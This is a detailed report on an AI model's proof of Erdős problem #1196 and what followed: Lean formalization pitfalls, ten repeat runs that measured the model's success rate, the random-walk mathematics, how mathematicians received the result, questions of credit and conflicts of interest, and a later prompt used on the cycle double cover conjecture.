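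A formal proof doesn't show that the text it came from is correct. According to Scientific American, Math, Inc.'s systems can correct minor errors in a paper, so a text with such errors may still lead to a correct Lean proof. It isn't clear which text Gauss worked from. Castelvecchi refers to ChatGPT's solution, while Alexeev and colleagues write that Math, Inc. formalized "a version of our proof". Either way, the label "Proved (Lean)" applies to the theorem, and the evidence that the model's own argument was sound comes from the people who read it.

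When the paper came out in early May, only two of its six main theorems had Lean proofs. One was the theorem that the primes have the largest Erdős sum, which Alexeev had formalized with OpenAI's Codex. Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy had already proved one of the other four in 2004, but readers had to rely on the paper's eight authors for the remaining three.

### The formal statement, line by line

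A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one Erdős and his colleagues had in mind. Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures includes a version of Bloom's question. In ordinary notation it comes to this:

The answer is "true" if and only if there is a function o, with o(x) tending to 0 as x grows, such that for every x > 0 and every primitive set A of numbers from x upwards,

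sum of 1/(log a · a) over all a in A < 1 + o(x)

A separate line defines a primitive set as one in which "no non-associated elements" divide each other. Two numbers are associated if each divides the other, as 3 and −3 do. Positive whole numbers are associated only when they are equal, so the definition agrees with the usual one.

**The answer.** Bloom's page poses a yes-or-no question, and the word "true" records that the answer is yes.

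The function o is the o(1) error term in the conjecture. Because it only has to shrink to zero, at any speed, the statement is weaker than the bound of 1 + O(1/log x) that Alexeev and colleagues prove.

The range "every x > 0" includes x = 2, where the primes have a sum of 1.6366. This is not a problem, because only the behaviour for large x matters and o(2) can be as large as needed.

Two of Lean's conventions affect the Erdős sum and are easy to miss. Lean treats 1/0 as 0, so the set {1} gets a sum of 0 instead of being undefined. It also assigns 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge, so a primitive set with an infinite Erdős sum would satisfy the bound when it should refute the conjecture. Erdős proved in 1935 that no such set exists, so the formal statement is faithful, but a reader has to know that theorem to be sure.

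The formal version uses "less than" where the conjecture uses "at most". The two are equivalent, because adding 1/x to the error turns an "at most" bound into a "less than" bound.

Most importantly, the function o comes before x and A in the statement, so a single error function has to work for all primitive sets at once. If the order were instead "for every x and every A, there is a function o", one could choose a new function each time, equal to 1 at that x and 0 everywhere beyond it. This function tends to zero, as required, and makes the bound at x equal to 2, which every primitive set satisfies because none has a sum above 1.6366. The altered statement follows in a few lines from what Lichtman proved in 2022, and Lean would accept the proof.

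Experts make slips of this kind too. As published on 4 May, Tao's blog post states the theorem about odd numbers for sets whose members have "at most" k prime factors, where the paper has "at least". With "at most", the theorem is false. For k = 2, the set {3} is a counterexample: its sum is 0.303, but the only number with two prime factors that are both 3 is 9, which contributes 0.051. Mathematicians will mentally correct the word as they read. In Lean, the dangerous slips are those that make a statement easier to prove, since one that makes it false does little damage because nobody can then prove it.

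For some problems, even a careful reader can't settle what the right statement is. Adamczewski and Bloom mention #741, which involves the "density" of a set, a word with several meanings. A Google DeepMind agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim is still open for a third. For his and Adamczewski's own benchmark, Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that an AI pipeline had translated into Lean.

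### What somebody in Price's position could do

A person with no training in mathematics but some patience with software could repeat much of this checking. Alexeev and colleagues cite the exact version of Math, Inc.'s files and of Lean, so anyone can download both and run the check. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on, and any "sorry" will appear in that list. Comparator can test whether the theorem matches a trusted statement word for word. If the wording differs, an AI can try to write a proof that one version implies the other, and Lean can check that proof.

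Making a new formal proof was harder for an outsider in April. Math, Inc. was taking registrations for early access to Gauss, and Price had Barreto to run it for him. Alexeev's work with Codex shows that general coding agents were an alternative, but Alexeev is a mathematician and could tell when the agent went wrong.

Such a person could be nearly certain of the theorem without understanding it if they had a trusted formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts. If they had no trusted statement, they would need someone who could do the kind of reading described above. They would also need help if the formalization failed, because the cause might be a false proof or a gap in Lean's library, and they may not be able to tell which. Lean also can't show that a result is new, and a formal proof would not have shown Price that the interesting part of his 80-minute answer was the choice of the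 von Mangoldt function.

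## The reasoning record and ten repeat runs

One success doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 Pro would usually find the von Mangoldt walk or whether Price got a lucky run. To find out, people studied the record of the 80-minute run and gave the model the same problem again.

### What the reasoning summary contains

The reasoning summary in Price's chat is 55 pages long but still condensed, and OpenAI does not publish the full text. A commenter on Bloom's page attributed this to fear of "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's reasoning text.

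According to the most detailed reading of the summary, in the same thread, the model took up the LYM method's idea of a random chain early in the run. The finished proof also uses this idea. About halfway through, the model seemed to abandon it for quite different ones, and at one point it started looking for counterexamples. Later it came back to random chains.

When it came back, it used weights close to those of the largest-prime walk, about 1/(n log P) for a number n with largest prime factor P. But the proof needed weights of 1/(n log n). For n = 30,030, whose largest prime factor is 13, the first weight is about four times the second.

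The von Mangoldt function does not appear in the summary. The last approach on record is therefore close to the one in which earlier mathematicians lost a factor of e^γ, but the proof that comes next in the chat avoids that loss. The summary is consistent with several explanations. The program that condensed the reasoning may have left out the decisive step. The model may also have worked with the odds log p/log n for a while without naming the function, or it may have found the walk only at the very end.

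Tao wanted to find where in the reasoning the von Mangoldt idea first came up, and where the model could have dropped it, as it had dropped many other ideas, but kept it. He wrote in the thread that solving a problem also takes "filtering", or separating one viable idea from many bad ones, and that he saw little of this in the summary.

He also suggested an unflattering explanation. People were giving Erdős problems to thousands of instances of these models and posting almost only the successes. heise online quotes him calling this "survivor bias". If enough instances try ideas more or less at random, a few will succeed, and the record of a successful run will contain no strategy because there was none.

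### Asking the model to explain itself

The computer scientist who continued Price's chat on 17 April wanted to recover the missing step by asking GPT-5.4 Pro for it, in what he called a "provenance audit". GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 Pro answered them in a conversation that began with its own proof. After Tao described the two moments he was looking for, the computer scientist had GPT-5.4 Thinking investigate further and posted its summary.

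According to that summary, the audit did not find the moment when the von Mangoldt idea appeared, though it gave a reason why the model kept the idea. Every approach had defects, but those of the successful one were "more repairable". Whenever a doubt came up, the model could turn it into a small check, such as whether the odds added up to 1 or whether a chain could meet the set twice, and the check passed. A competing approach, which sorted numbers by their smallest prime factor, kept running into the same error however the model adjusted it. The summary describes the whole search as opportunistic, with some recurring themes but no overall plan.

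Tao found the log "somewhat helpful, but still inconclusive" on the points that mattered most.

There are good reasons not to rely on the model's account. The model had its finished proof available when it answered, and anyone with that proof can work out which checks it must pass. A plausible description of those checks therefore doesn't show that the model remembered making them. The second round of questions also started from Tao's post, so the answers may reflect what he had asked about.

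Another commenter posted a suggestion from GPT-5.4 Thinking that follow-up questions can bring out steps a model had not put into words, especially if the model can still read its earlier hidden reasoning. The suggestion cited OpenAI's research on monitoring models' reasoning. Nobody in the thread established whether GPT-5.4 Pro could still read its hidden reasoning in a chat that somebody else had continued. If it couldn't, it was in much the same position as any other reader of the 55 pages.

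Only OpenAI could compare the answers with the full text. Tao (2026) complains that AI tools in general are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially when a company keeps their inner workings secret. His essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, is based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians.

### Whether the walk was hard to find

One commenter in the thread first thought that the AI had been "lucky", because Barreto's weight for the walk that removes one prime at a time had not been enough to prove #1196. The model seemed to have found the one walk that worked among several that looked just as good.

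Someone, probably Will Sawin, objected in a reply that the simpler walk also has other balanced weights, and the first commenter agreed. For most large numbers the two walks are nearly the same, because large prime factors rarely repeat and small ones contribute little to the number's size.

The simpler walk, which removes one prime at a time, also proves the conjecture. Suppose every multiple m of n carries its target mass, 1/(m log m). The walk then brings most numbers close to their own targets, and brings too much only to numbers with many repeated small primes. A power of 2, for example, receives about one and a half times its target. Such numbers are rare, and the surpluses over all n above x add up to at most a constant times 1/log x. The flow version of the proof already allows for an error of that size.

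The writer of the reply thought it was "not exactly luck" that the von Mangoldt walk works so well, since its rule for arriving mass does not depend on the prime factors of n. He still suspected that finding the walk took some luck, because AI did not do well enough on similar problems for him to expect such a find every time.

Another commenter showed how one might arrive at the walk by guessing its general form and working out the details. Give each whole number q a weight w(q), and let the walk move from n to n/q with probability

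w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the sum of w(q) over all divisors q of n

For the target 1/(n log n), the mass arriving at n must not exceed the target, which means that

log n · (sum of w(q)/(q · log(nq) · C(nq)) over all q) ≤ 1

C(nq) is the awkward term because it may depend on all the prime factors of nq. The sum becomes manageable if C depends only on the size of the number, and since log(nq) already appears, the obvious choice is C(n) = log n. The commenter reported that when he tried to reconstruct the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model "strongly gravitated" to this choice.

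That choice determines all the weights. C(1) = log 1 = 0, so w(1) is 0. The divisors of 2 are 1 and 2, so w(2) must be log 2, and likewise w(3) is log 3. For 4, w(2) + w(4) must equal log 4, so w(4) is log 2. For 6, w(2) and w(3) already add up to log 6, so w(6) is 0. These are the values of the von Mangoldt function, and the same procedure gives all the others.

The commenter's chatbot was explaining a proof that already existed, which makes the walk look easy to find. Settling on the right general form is much harder when nobody knows whether any such form will work. In a post that a Hacker News user quoted, Lichtman said that the proof looks strikingly compact afterwards but that the construction is "quite special among many similar variations".

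One such variation, which uses C(n) = log² n instead of log n, shows what he may have meant. The resulting weights are never negative, so they give a valid walk, and the target still stays nearly in balance. But w(6) is now 2 · log 2 · log 3, so the walk can divide by 6 in a single step. In general, it takes longer steps and skips more numbers, so more starting mass is needed for each number to receive its target. The total starting mass, and therefore the upper bound on the Erdős sum, is about 1.5, which is worse than the 1.399 that Lichtman already had.

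So a few nearby walks work and others fail. A solver who knew the LYM method and tried several kinds of weights had a reasonable chance of finding a walk that works. Measuring GPT-5.4 Pro's chance requires an experiment.

### The ten runs by Arb Research

Tao proposed the experiment in the same post where he raised survivor bias. He suggested giving #1196 to more instances of the model, with internet access turned off so they couldn't find the published proof. He also asked whoever did this to announce it beforehand and promise to report the results, good or bad.

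Arb Research, a research consultancy, then sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro. Its prompt asked the model not to search the internet. The thread contains no announcement from before the runs, so the experiment may have met only part of Tao's request, but Arb did report its failures. Gavin Leech of Arb gave a commenter the times, and the commenter posted them with the length of each answer:

| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Claimed a proof |
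|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | no |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | no |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | yes |

The eight runs that claimed a proof took about 55 minutes on average, and all were faster than Price's. If Price's run was of the same kind as the other ten, it had a one in eleven chance of being the slowest, so chance alone could explain the difference.

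Leech didn't know what had happened in run 8 and thought it might have been a technical fault. Run 8 resembles the answer the Hacker News user got, with no visible thinking, after selecting the Pro setting. The model claimed a proof in eight of the other nine runs.

The two unsuccessful runs produced the longest answers, and both answers described the conjecture as plausible without claiming a proof. This is reassuring, especially for run 1, which lasted more than an hour and ended with an explicit statement that the model had no proof.

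### The methods in the repeat runs

Tao read the answers quickly and found that nearly all the runs had tried to build a random chain that meets each number with a suitable probability. Many answers used the name "Lubell method" for this, after one of the three mathematicians behind the LYM method. Several reached the exact inequality for ν_Λ, which Price's run had not. But none of the ten highlighted the von Mangoldt walk or mentioned flow networks.

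Runs 4 and 7 built their chains from random waiting times that Tao called exponential clocks. A clock with rate log p lasts beyond s with probability p^(−s). Alexeev and colleagues use such clocks for the random process behind ν_Λ. They call this process the zeta process and say that it was implicit in several of Arb's proofs.

In their version, each prime p has an infinite row of independent clocks, all with rate log p. For a given s above 1, the exponent of p in a random whole number is the number of consecutive clocks, counted from the start of p's row, that last beyond s. This exponent is at least k with probability p^(−ks). Choosing every prime's exponent this way produces the number n with probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s).

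As s grows, more clocks run out, so the counts can only fall and the numbers form a divisibility chain. As s falls towards 1, the chain starts at 1 and grows without limit.

Suppose the chain is at 12 = 2 · 2 · 3. Three clocks matter now, the first two for the prime 2 and the first one for 3. If the second clock for 2 runs out next, one factor of 2 disappears and the chain moves to 6. If the first clock for 2 runs out, the row is broken at its start, both factors of 2 disappear, and the chain moves to 3. If the clock for 3 runs out, the chain moves to 4. The rates are log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12, so the probabilities are

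log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12

These are the odds of the von Mangoldt walk from 12. A run that builds its chain from these clocks therefore uses the same walk, whether or not it mentions the von Mangoldt function, and is closer to Price's proof than its vocabulary suggests.

Some of Arb's proofs used a somewhat different process, which also appears in a solution to #1217. One way to set it up is to give each prime p a single clock and include p as a factor as many times as s fits into that clock's waiting time. For example, if the clock for 2 lasts until 3.5, the clock for 3 until 1.3, and every other clock less than 1.1, then the chain runs through 1, 2, 4, 12 and 24 as s falls from 4 to 1.1. The chain adds one prime at a time, so it never jumps over the primes as the von Mangoldt walk sometimes does. However, its probabilities depend somewhat on the factors of n, which makes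 them harder to work with.

A commenter had Google's Gemini compare Arb's proofs with earlier work and found that Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had already studied the random number for a single value of s. He thought the new step was to join the numbers for all values of s into one divisibility chain, and he credited it to the AI proofs and the human analysis that followed.

Tao concluded that there were "several natural ways to proceed", any of which makes the problem quite tractable, and that earlier mathematicians had concentrated on a less suitable approach. Another commenter took the variety of workable proofs as a sign that the method was robust. He also doubted that a model could find a completely new approach by chance, because there are far too many possibilities to try.

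### How much the ten runs can show

By a standard calculation, eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. At the lower end, Price would have been slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

But the result rules out the kind of luck Tao worried about. If GPT-5.4 Pro had only a 2% chance of solving #1196 in each run, roughly the success rate in the database of AI attempts that The Decoder described, the chance of eight or more proofs in ten runs would be about one in a trillion.

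The count of eight comes from a quick reading, and nobody seems to have published a line-by-line check of all the answers, so some of the claimed proofs may have gaps. Alexeev and colleagues call several of them proofs of the theorem, and the clock construction is correct. Even if only four of the eight were sound, a model with a 2% success rate would produce at least four correct proofs in only about one in 33,000 sets of ten runs.

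A bigger weakness is that the model was asked not to search but wasn't technically blocked from doing so. Its training data ended in August 2025, so it could have found Price's proof only by searching, but by late April the proof and the discussion of it were online. Several runs also found the inequality for ν_Λ that people had derived in the thread, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign that the model had searched. The best evidence against a search is that the thread mentions the von Mangoldt function repeatedly, and a model that had read it would probably have used the name.

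It also matters that all ten runs came from one model. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes five runs in which three recent models proved the propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. In the earlier results they cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and this held across models. The use of random chains in nearly all of Arb's runs may therefore reflect the habits of GPT-5.4 Pro more than how obvious the approach is. This does not weaken the estimate of how often GPT-5.4 Pro solves the problem, because Price used the same model.

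Repeat runs don't always come out this way. The website Garry's List reported that Epoch AI gave plain GPT-5.4 eleven attempts at a problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had designed to defeat AI, and only one succeeded. Someone who saw only that attempt could have described it much as people described Price's.

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Arb's runs supply the denominator for #1196, but not for everything else that Price and Barreto tried. The low success rate across many problems is compatible with the high one on this problem. For example, if 2 problems in 100 were like #1196, with an 80% chance of success per run, and the model never solved the other 98, one run on each problem would give 1.6 successes on average, which is within the range reported in the database.

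On this view, Price was lucky mostly in his choice of problem. He knew too little about #1196 to recognise it as a good candidate, but he made up for that by trying one problem after another. Once he had chosen it, a proof was likely.

### Whether the wording mattered

The repeat runs reveal less about Price's prompt because the only part of Arb's wording that Tao mentions is the request not to search. If Arb copied Price's four sentences, the runs show that the same prompt works repeatedly, but not which parts of it help. If Arb wrote its own prompt, they show that the model didn't need Price's mention of a "test" or his two requests for creative ideas.

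Some Hacker News readers tried Price's prompt. One used the Pro setting and got an answer in 20 minutes, but said he didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether it was right. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 Pro by then, so he may have been using a different model. Another tried the same prompt on the free plan and didn't come close to a proof. These are weak evidence because each was a single attempt that no expert checked. The failure on the free plan is at least consistent with Will Brian's hypergraph problem, where newer models succeeded without Price or Barreto and older ones did not.

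Nobody seems to have published a comparison of different wordings on #1196. A useful comparison would try three prompts: the bare question, the question with a statement that it is unsolved, and Price's full prompt. The second would test Barreto's belief that models give up on problems they recognize as open.

Ten runs of each version would be too few. If Price's prompt succeeds 80% of the time and the bare question 50%, a test would need about 40 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 55 minutes per run, 80 runs would take about 73 hours of model time. The model's training data would also have to end before April 2026, and its internet access would have to be switched off.

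## What mathematicians made of it, May 2026 onward

Alexeev and colleagues released their paper on 1 May 2026, eighteen days after Price's run, and Tao announced it on his blog on 4 May. The paper has six main theorems. One settles #1196, three settle other open conjectures, and two are known results with new proofs. All six proofs rely on random divisibility chains, and five use the von Mangoldt walk or an altered version of it.

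### What else the walk proved

Lichtman's 2022 proof that the primes have the largest Erdős sum (#164 on Bloom's site) took a 21-page paper. The new proof takes a couple of pages, plus some preliminary estimates. It starts by altering the von Mangoldt walk so that every walk ends at a prime and can't skip past the primes to 1. From 8, the original walk moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, while the altered walk moves to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3.

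The primes receive slightly more mass than before, and the argument would fail if any number n received more than its target of 1/(n log n). The primes still stay within their targets. At the prime 2, the original walk leaves at least a third of the target unfilled, and the change adds only about 16% of the target.

The process can also run upwards. Each prime p starts with a mass of 1/(p log p), and each n passes to nq the amount that nq would have sent down to n. Any mass left over is discarded. The mass passing through each n is then 1/(n log n). An upward path meets a primitive set at most once, so the set's Erdős sum can't exceed the starting mass, which is the Erdős sum of the primes.

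Alexeev and colleagues also proved a related result, that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger sum than the number 2 has on its own, about 0.721. Lichtman had answered the corresponding question for every odd prime, but not for 2. They halve every member of the set, start a mass of 1/log 2 at the number 1, and run the walk upwards.

The corrected Banks–Martin conjecture, which covers only odd primes, compares primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors with the set of numbers that have exactly k. The von Mangoldt walk sometimes skips the numbers with exactly k prime factors, so Alexeev and colleagues use a walk that removes one prime at a time. They also multiply the weight of each prime p by p/(p − 2), which favours small primes. From 45 = 3 · 3 · 5, the walk removes a 3 with probability 0.71, compared with 0.58 without the extra factor.

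The factor makes no sense for p = 2, but the conjecture is false in that case anyway. Numbers with exactly seven prime factors all have at least six, but their Erdős sum is larger than that of the numbers with exactly six.

In problem #1217, the walk serves the opposite purpose. Take a set A of whole numbers, not necessarily primitive, and suppose that, for some positive Δ, the Erdős sum of its members up to x is about Δ log log x for arbitrarily large x. (For the set of all whole numbers, Δ is 1.) Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that A then contains an infinite divisibility chain with at least about Δ log log x members up to x, for arbitrarily large x.

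The upward walk from 1 passes through each n with probability close to 1/(n log n), so on average it meets A about Δ log log x times before x. Some path must therefore meet A at least that often. The difficulty is finding a single path that does so for infinitely many x. Alexeev and colleagues do this by showing that a few paths that meet A exceptionally often can't account for the whole average.

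#1196 on its own already gives long finite chains, an observation that the paper credits to a comment from ChatGPT. Suppose a set of very large numbers has an Erdős sum of 9.5. Sort its members by the length of the longest chain within the set that ends at each one. Two members with the same length can't divide each other, so every group is primitive and has a sum barely above 1 at most. There must be at least ten groups, and so a chain of ten members. But chains found in different ranges may have nothing to do with one another, and there is no obvious way to join them into an infinite one.

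### One neighbouring problem solved and one out of reach

Przemek Chojecki had applied the idea to another Erdős problem before the paper came out. In *Erdős Problem #858*, Bloom credits the solution to "Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro". The problem relaxes the definition of a primitive set by allowing one member a to divide another member b, unless every prime factor of b/a is larger than a. The goal is to find how large the sum of 1/n can be for such a set of numbers up to N.

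All the numbers from √N to N qualify, because if a is at least √N and b/a is larger than a, then b is larger than N. The sum of their reciprocals is about half of log N. Chojecki showed that the best possible sum is about 0.619 log N. He couldn't get the model to prove this in one prompt, and called his first write-up "a messy result of back-and-forth" with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro. A reader who checked the shorter version told him he was rushing. His Lean version still assumed two analytic facts.

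Alexeev and colleagues also name a question that their method doesn't solve, #143. The question is whether the sum of 1/(x log x) must be finite over a set of real numbers, rather than whole numbers, in which no multiple of one member lies within 1 of another.

But near-divisibility doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Twice 10 is within 1 of 20.9, and three times 20.9 is within 1 of 62.8, but no multiple of 10 is within 1 of 62.8, so a random walk has no divisibility chains to follow. As of May, the best known result was a weaker bound that Lichtman and two other mathematicians had proved by a different method.

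### What the model did, theorem by theorem

The paper ends with a disclosure of AI use. The disclosure covers only the first proof of each theorem, because people wrote and reviewed the published versions.

| Theorem | The model's part in the first proof | The human part |
|---|---|---|
| #1196 | GPT-5.4 Pro produced it in an autonomous run | Price's prompt |
| #1217 | GPT-5.4 Pro produced it in "a similar run" | None listed |
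| The primes have the largest sum (#164) | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted | The downward chain, and the suggestion of two key inequalities |
| Corrected Banks–Martin conjecture | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted, and ChatGPT ran numerical tests for one inequality | Not itemised |
| Primitive sets of even numbers | GPT-5.4 Pro "helped prove" it | Not itemised |
| An inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy | None listed | Apparently all of it |

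"Assisted" and "helped" could mean anything from supplying a lemma to writing most of the argument. Tao's blog post describes mixed cases in which people would suggest an inequality and AI tools would quickly test it numerically or even prove it. He adds that some of the work was traditional pen-and-paper calculation, which probably includes the last row of the table.

The model worked alone on the two questions that Erdős and his colleagues had already stated precisely. People guided it more when the aim was to adapt the walk to new purposes. The model might have been able to do the rest by itself too, since the disclosure doesn't mention anyone asking it to.

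### The wrong turn at move one

Lichtman wrote on X, in a post Castelvecchi quotes, that it was as if AI had found a new chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". He said the usual first step had seemed so natural since 1935 that nobody looked for a way around it. That step had led him to many-dimensional integrals, on which he spent years, and he wrote in the thread on Bloom's page that it was satisfying to see "this 'Gordian knot' being cut".

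Tao used a similar image but drew a more modest conclusion. He told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that there seemed to have been "some kind of mental block". If so, the problem was easier than the years of failure suggest, because everyone was trying the same hard approach. The model claimed a proof in eight of ten repeat runs, which supports his view.

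Accounts conflict over what the wrong turn was. According to Physics World, mathematicians had followed Erdős in treating the problem as one about probability, and the model did not. But heise online presents probability as the model's own contribution. Since both arguments can be written with or without probability, the description Tao settled on in the thread fits the mathematics best. He said that earlier methods kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new ones use all its prime factors.

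### How important the result is

Tao told Scientific American that the proof was "a nice achievement" and that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance". According to The Decoder, he also said the method's link to Markov processes would be a meaningful contribution to "the anatomy of integers" that goes well beyond this one problem. The anatomy of integers is the study of how many prime factors large numbers typically have and how big those factors are.

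A commenter on Bloom's page gave examples of what the method can do there. In one, the von Mangoldt walk starts at a large random number n. Each step divides the current number by some q, and the ratio of log q to the logarithm of the current number is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Each step therefore shrinks the logarithm by a random factor, typically about e, so it takes about log log n steps to get from log n down to something small. Nearly every step removes a single prime, so n should have about log log n prime factors. For a 100-digit number, that is between five and six.

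G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan proved this law more than a century ago. The commenter sketched new derivations of several such classical results, though only for a special kind of average over the whole numbers. Tao imagines a "developmental anatomy of integers", in which a number gains or loses primes over time and a primitive set represents a moment that can occur at most once in each number's history. The method has reorganised much of the known theory and settled several conjectures about primitive sets. In May, mathematicians still only hoped that it would be useful elsewhere in number theory.

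Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. This is higher praise than it sounds, because Litt was critical of the hype and fairly unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics. But he also thought the sceptics were wrong about AI's future in the field, and he was puzzled that models with so much mathematical knowledge weren't already producing big discoveries.

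On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Litt called this the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself, which implies that he had not found the #1196 proof exciting in that way. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one contributor described the conjecture as the first "famous" open problem that AI had solved without human intervention, at least in his mathematical circles. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

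These judgements put #1196 a step lower, mainly because fewer mathematicians had heard of it. Joshua Zelinsky, who summed up the case for the result on Reddit's mathematics forum, thought the problem was "decently well known" but not among the most famous Erdős problems. But anyone with a Pro subscription could have used the model that solved #1196, while the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was available only inside OpenAI.

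### Original or only clever

Lichtman admired the proof but reportedly preferred to call it "clever" rather than "original". One reader defended the distinction, arguing that original mathematics introduces new concepts. By that standard he has a point, since the von Mangoldt function is more than a century old and the LYM method dates from the 1950s and 1960s. The model's achievement was to combine them on this problem, which nobody else had done.

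People then developed most of the theory around the proof, including the general account of walks and balanced weights. François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World in late May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. The case of #1196 is less clear-cut, because the random clocks behind the exactly balanced weight were already implicit in several of the repeat runs, although it was people who recognised them as a process worth naming and studying.

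But most human research would also fail a test that demands new concepts. Zelinsky judged the approach by whether it departed from the existing literature and would lead to further proofs. He thought it met both criteria, and the May paper supports him on both.

Physics World also reported a different worry from David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about mathematics. He argues that mathematicians learn little from a proof that only a computer can follow, however certain it is. For #1196, people avoided this problem by rewriting the proof. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) uses the case as an example of people having to reconstruct an AI's argument by hand before anyone could judge its value. On this view, software might take over part of that reconstruction but can't replace the understanding.

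Some people would have preferred that nobody use AI on these problems. One critic on a technology forum described Erdős's questions as small conjectures that let newcomers into serious number theory, with a little money and fame for whoever solved them, and complained that companies were "nuking and paving the whole space" to advertise their models. That description fits #1196 poorly, since a specialist had failed to solve it in seven years, but it fits the easier problems on Bloom's site better. Barreto had started with one of those, which he solved without AI, and a student who wants to do the same now has fewer to choose from.

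### Who gets the credit

Newspapers and magazines mostly gave the credit to Price. Scientific American opened by saying he had "just cracked a 60-year-old problem", but later wrote that he "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve" it. heise online wrote that he had solved the problem with a single prompt. Castelvecchi was more careful and wrote that Price "got" ChatGPT to solve it.

Bloom credits the solution of #1196 to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)", putting the model first. For #858, where Chojecki went back and forth with the model many times, Bloom puts the person first. The difference sensibly reflects how much each person had to do. Tao similarly writes in his blog post that #1196 was "first solved by an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)".

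Price is listed fifth among the eight authors because the order is alphabetical, and the paper doesn't specify what each person contributed. Authors normally vouch for what they publish, and Price must have relied on the other seven to do that. But without his run there would have been no paper, or at least not in May. Will Brian had offered him and Barreto co-authorship on the same basis.

Counting problem numbers can also give AI too much credit. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey from August, includes #1196, #1217 and #164 among its AI-assisted results, although #164 was no longer open. The survey states that its list is not a definitive count of open problems solved by AI.

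### Who had a stake in it

Several people who did the work or praised it had ties to AI companies. The paper lists Alexeev's affiliation as OpenAI and Barreto's as his Cambridge college, although Barreto had already said he would soon join OpenAI. The use of an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro suggests that somebody on the team had access to it before its release. Sébastien Bubeck, who called the progress "incredible" in Castelvecchi's article, also works at OpenAI.

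The paper lists Lichtman's affiliation as Stanford. Critics online pointed out that he is also involved with Math, Inc., the start-up whose program formalized the proof, and one wanted an ethics commission to investigate. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, he also co-organized a Stanford symposium on AI and the future of mathematics, and its outside sponsors included an asset management firm.

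None of this casts doubt on the theorem, since Lean checks a proof the same way whoever submits it. It could affect how warmly people describe the result, because calling something a "Book Proof" is a judgment of taste that Lean can't check. But Lichtman also had a reason to be less generous, since the model had proved a theorem he had wanted to prove himself for years. He reported that Bloom, who in October had publicly rebuked OpenAI for exaggerating its results, replied to him, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?"

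## Short prompts on other open problems, from July 2026

Price's prompt had worked on one problem with one model. In July 2026, OpenAI published the prompt it had used with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. That conjecture, which several mathematicians had posed in the 1970s, was much better known than #1196. The two prompts have much in common, but OpenAI's includes many things that Price left out.

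### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle is a loop along the edges that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. A bridge is an edge that is the only connection between two parts of a graph, so no cycle can cross it and get back. The conjecture says that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. On a cube, the six faces form such a list, because each of the 12 edges lies on two faces. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits Jaeger with observing that the same idea works for any graph without a bridge that can be drawn with no edges crossing.

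OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* is nearly 700 words long. About 125 of those words define the terms and state the conjecture. The rest are instructions, roughly eleven times as many words as Price used.

| | Price, #1196 | OpenAI, cycle double cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does an answer exist? | Hinted at by the word "test" | The model must assume that a proof exists |
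| Direction | Proof or disproof | Proof |
| Partial results | Excluded by the word "full" | Excluded by a list of six kinds |
| Web search | None | For background only |
| New ideas | Requested twice | A procedure for trying many approaches |
| Checking | Not mentioned | Agents that attack each candidate proof |
| Effort | Not mentioned | Up to 64 agents, at least eight hours |

OpenAI took what Barreto called "gaslighting" further than Price did. It told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, not to look up whether the conjecture was open, and not to answer that it was open. Nobody knew that the conjecture was true, so this assumption was risky. Price had avoided that risk by writing "proof or disproof" in his prompt.

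OpenAI described a way to organise the creativity that Price had simply asked for. A lead agent had to start other agents on very different approaches, without telling most of them which approach looked best so far. If an approach got stuck on a missing step as hard as the conjecture, the lead agent had to mark it as blocked until an agent proposed a new idea. Tao had looked for this kind of sorting in the summary of Price's run, but mostly hadn't found it.

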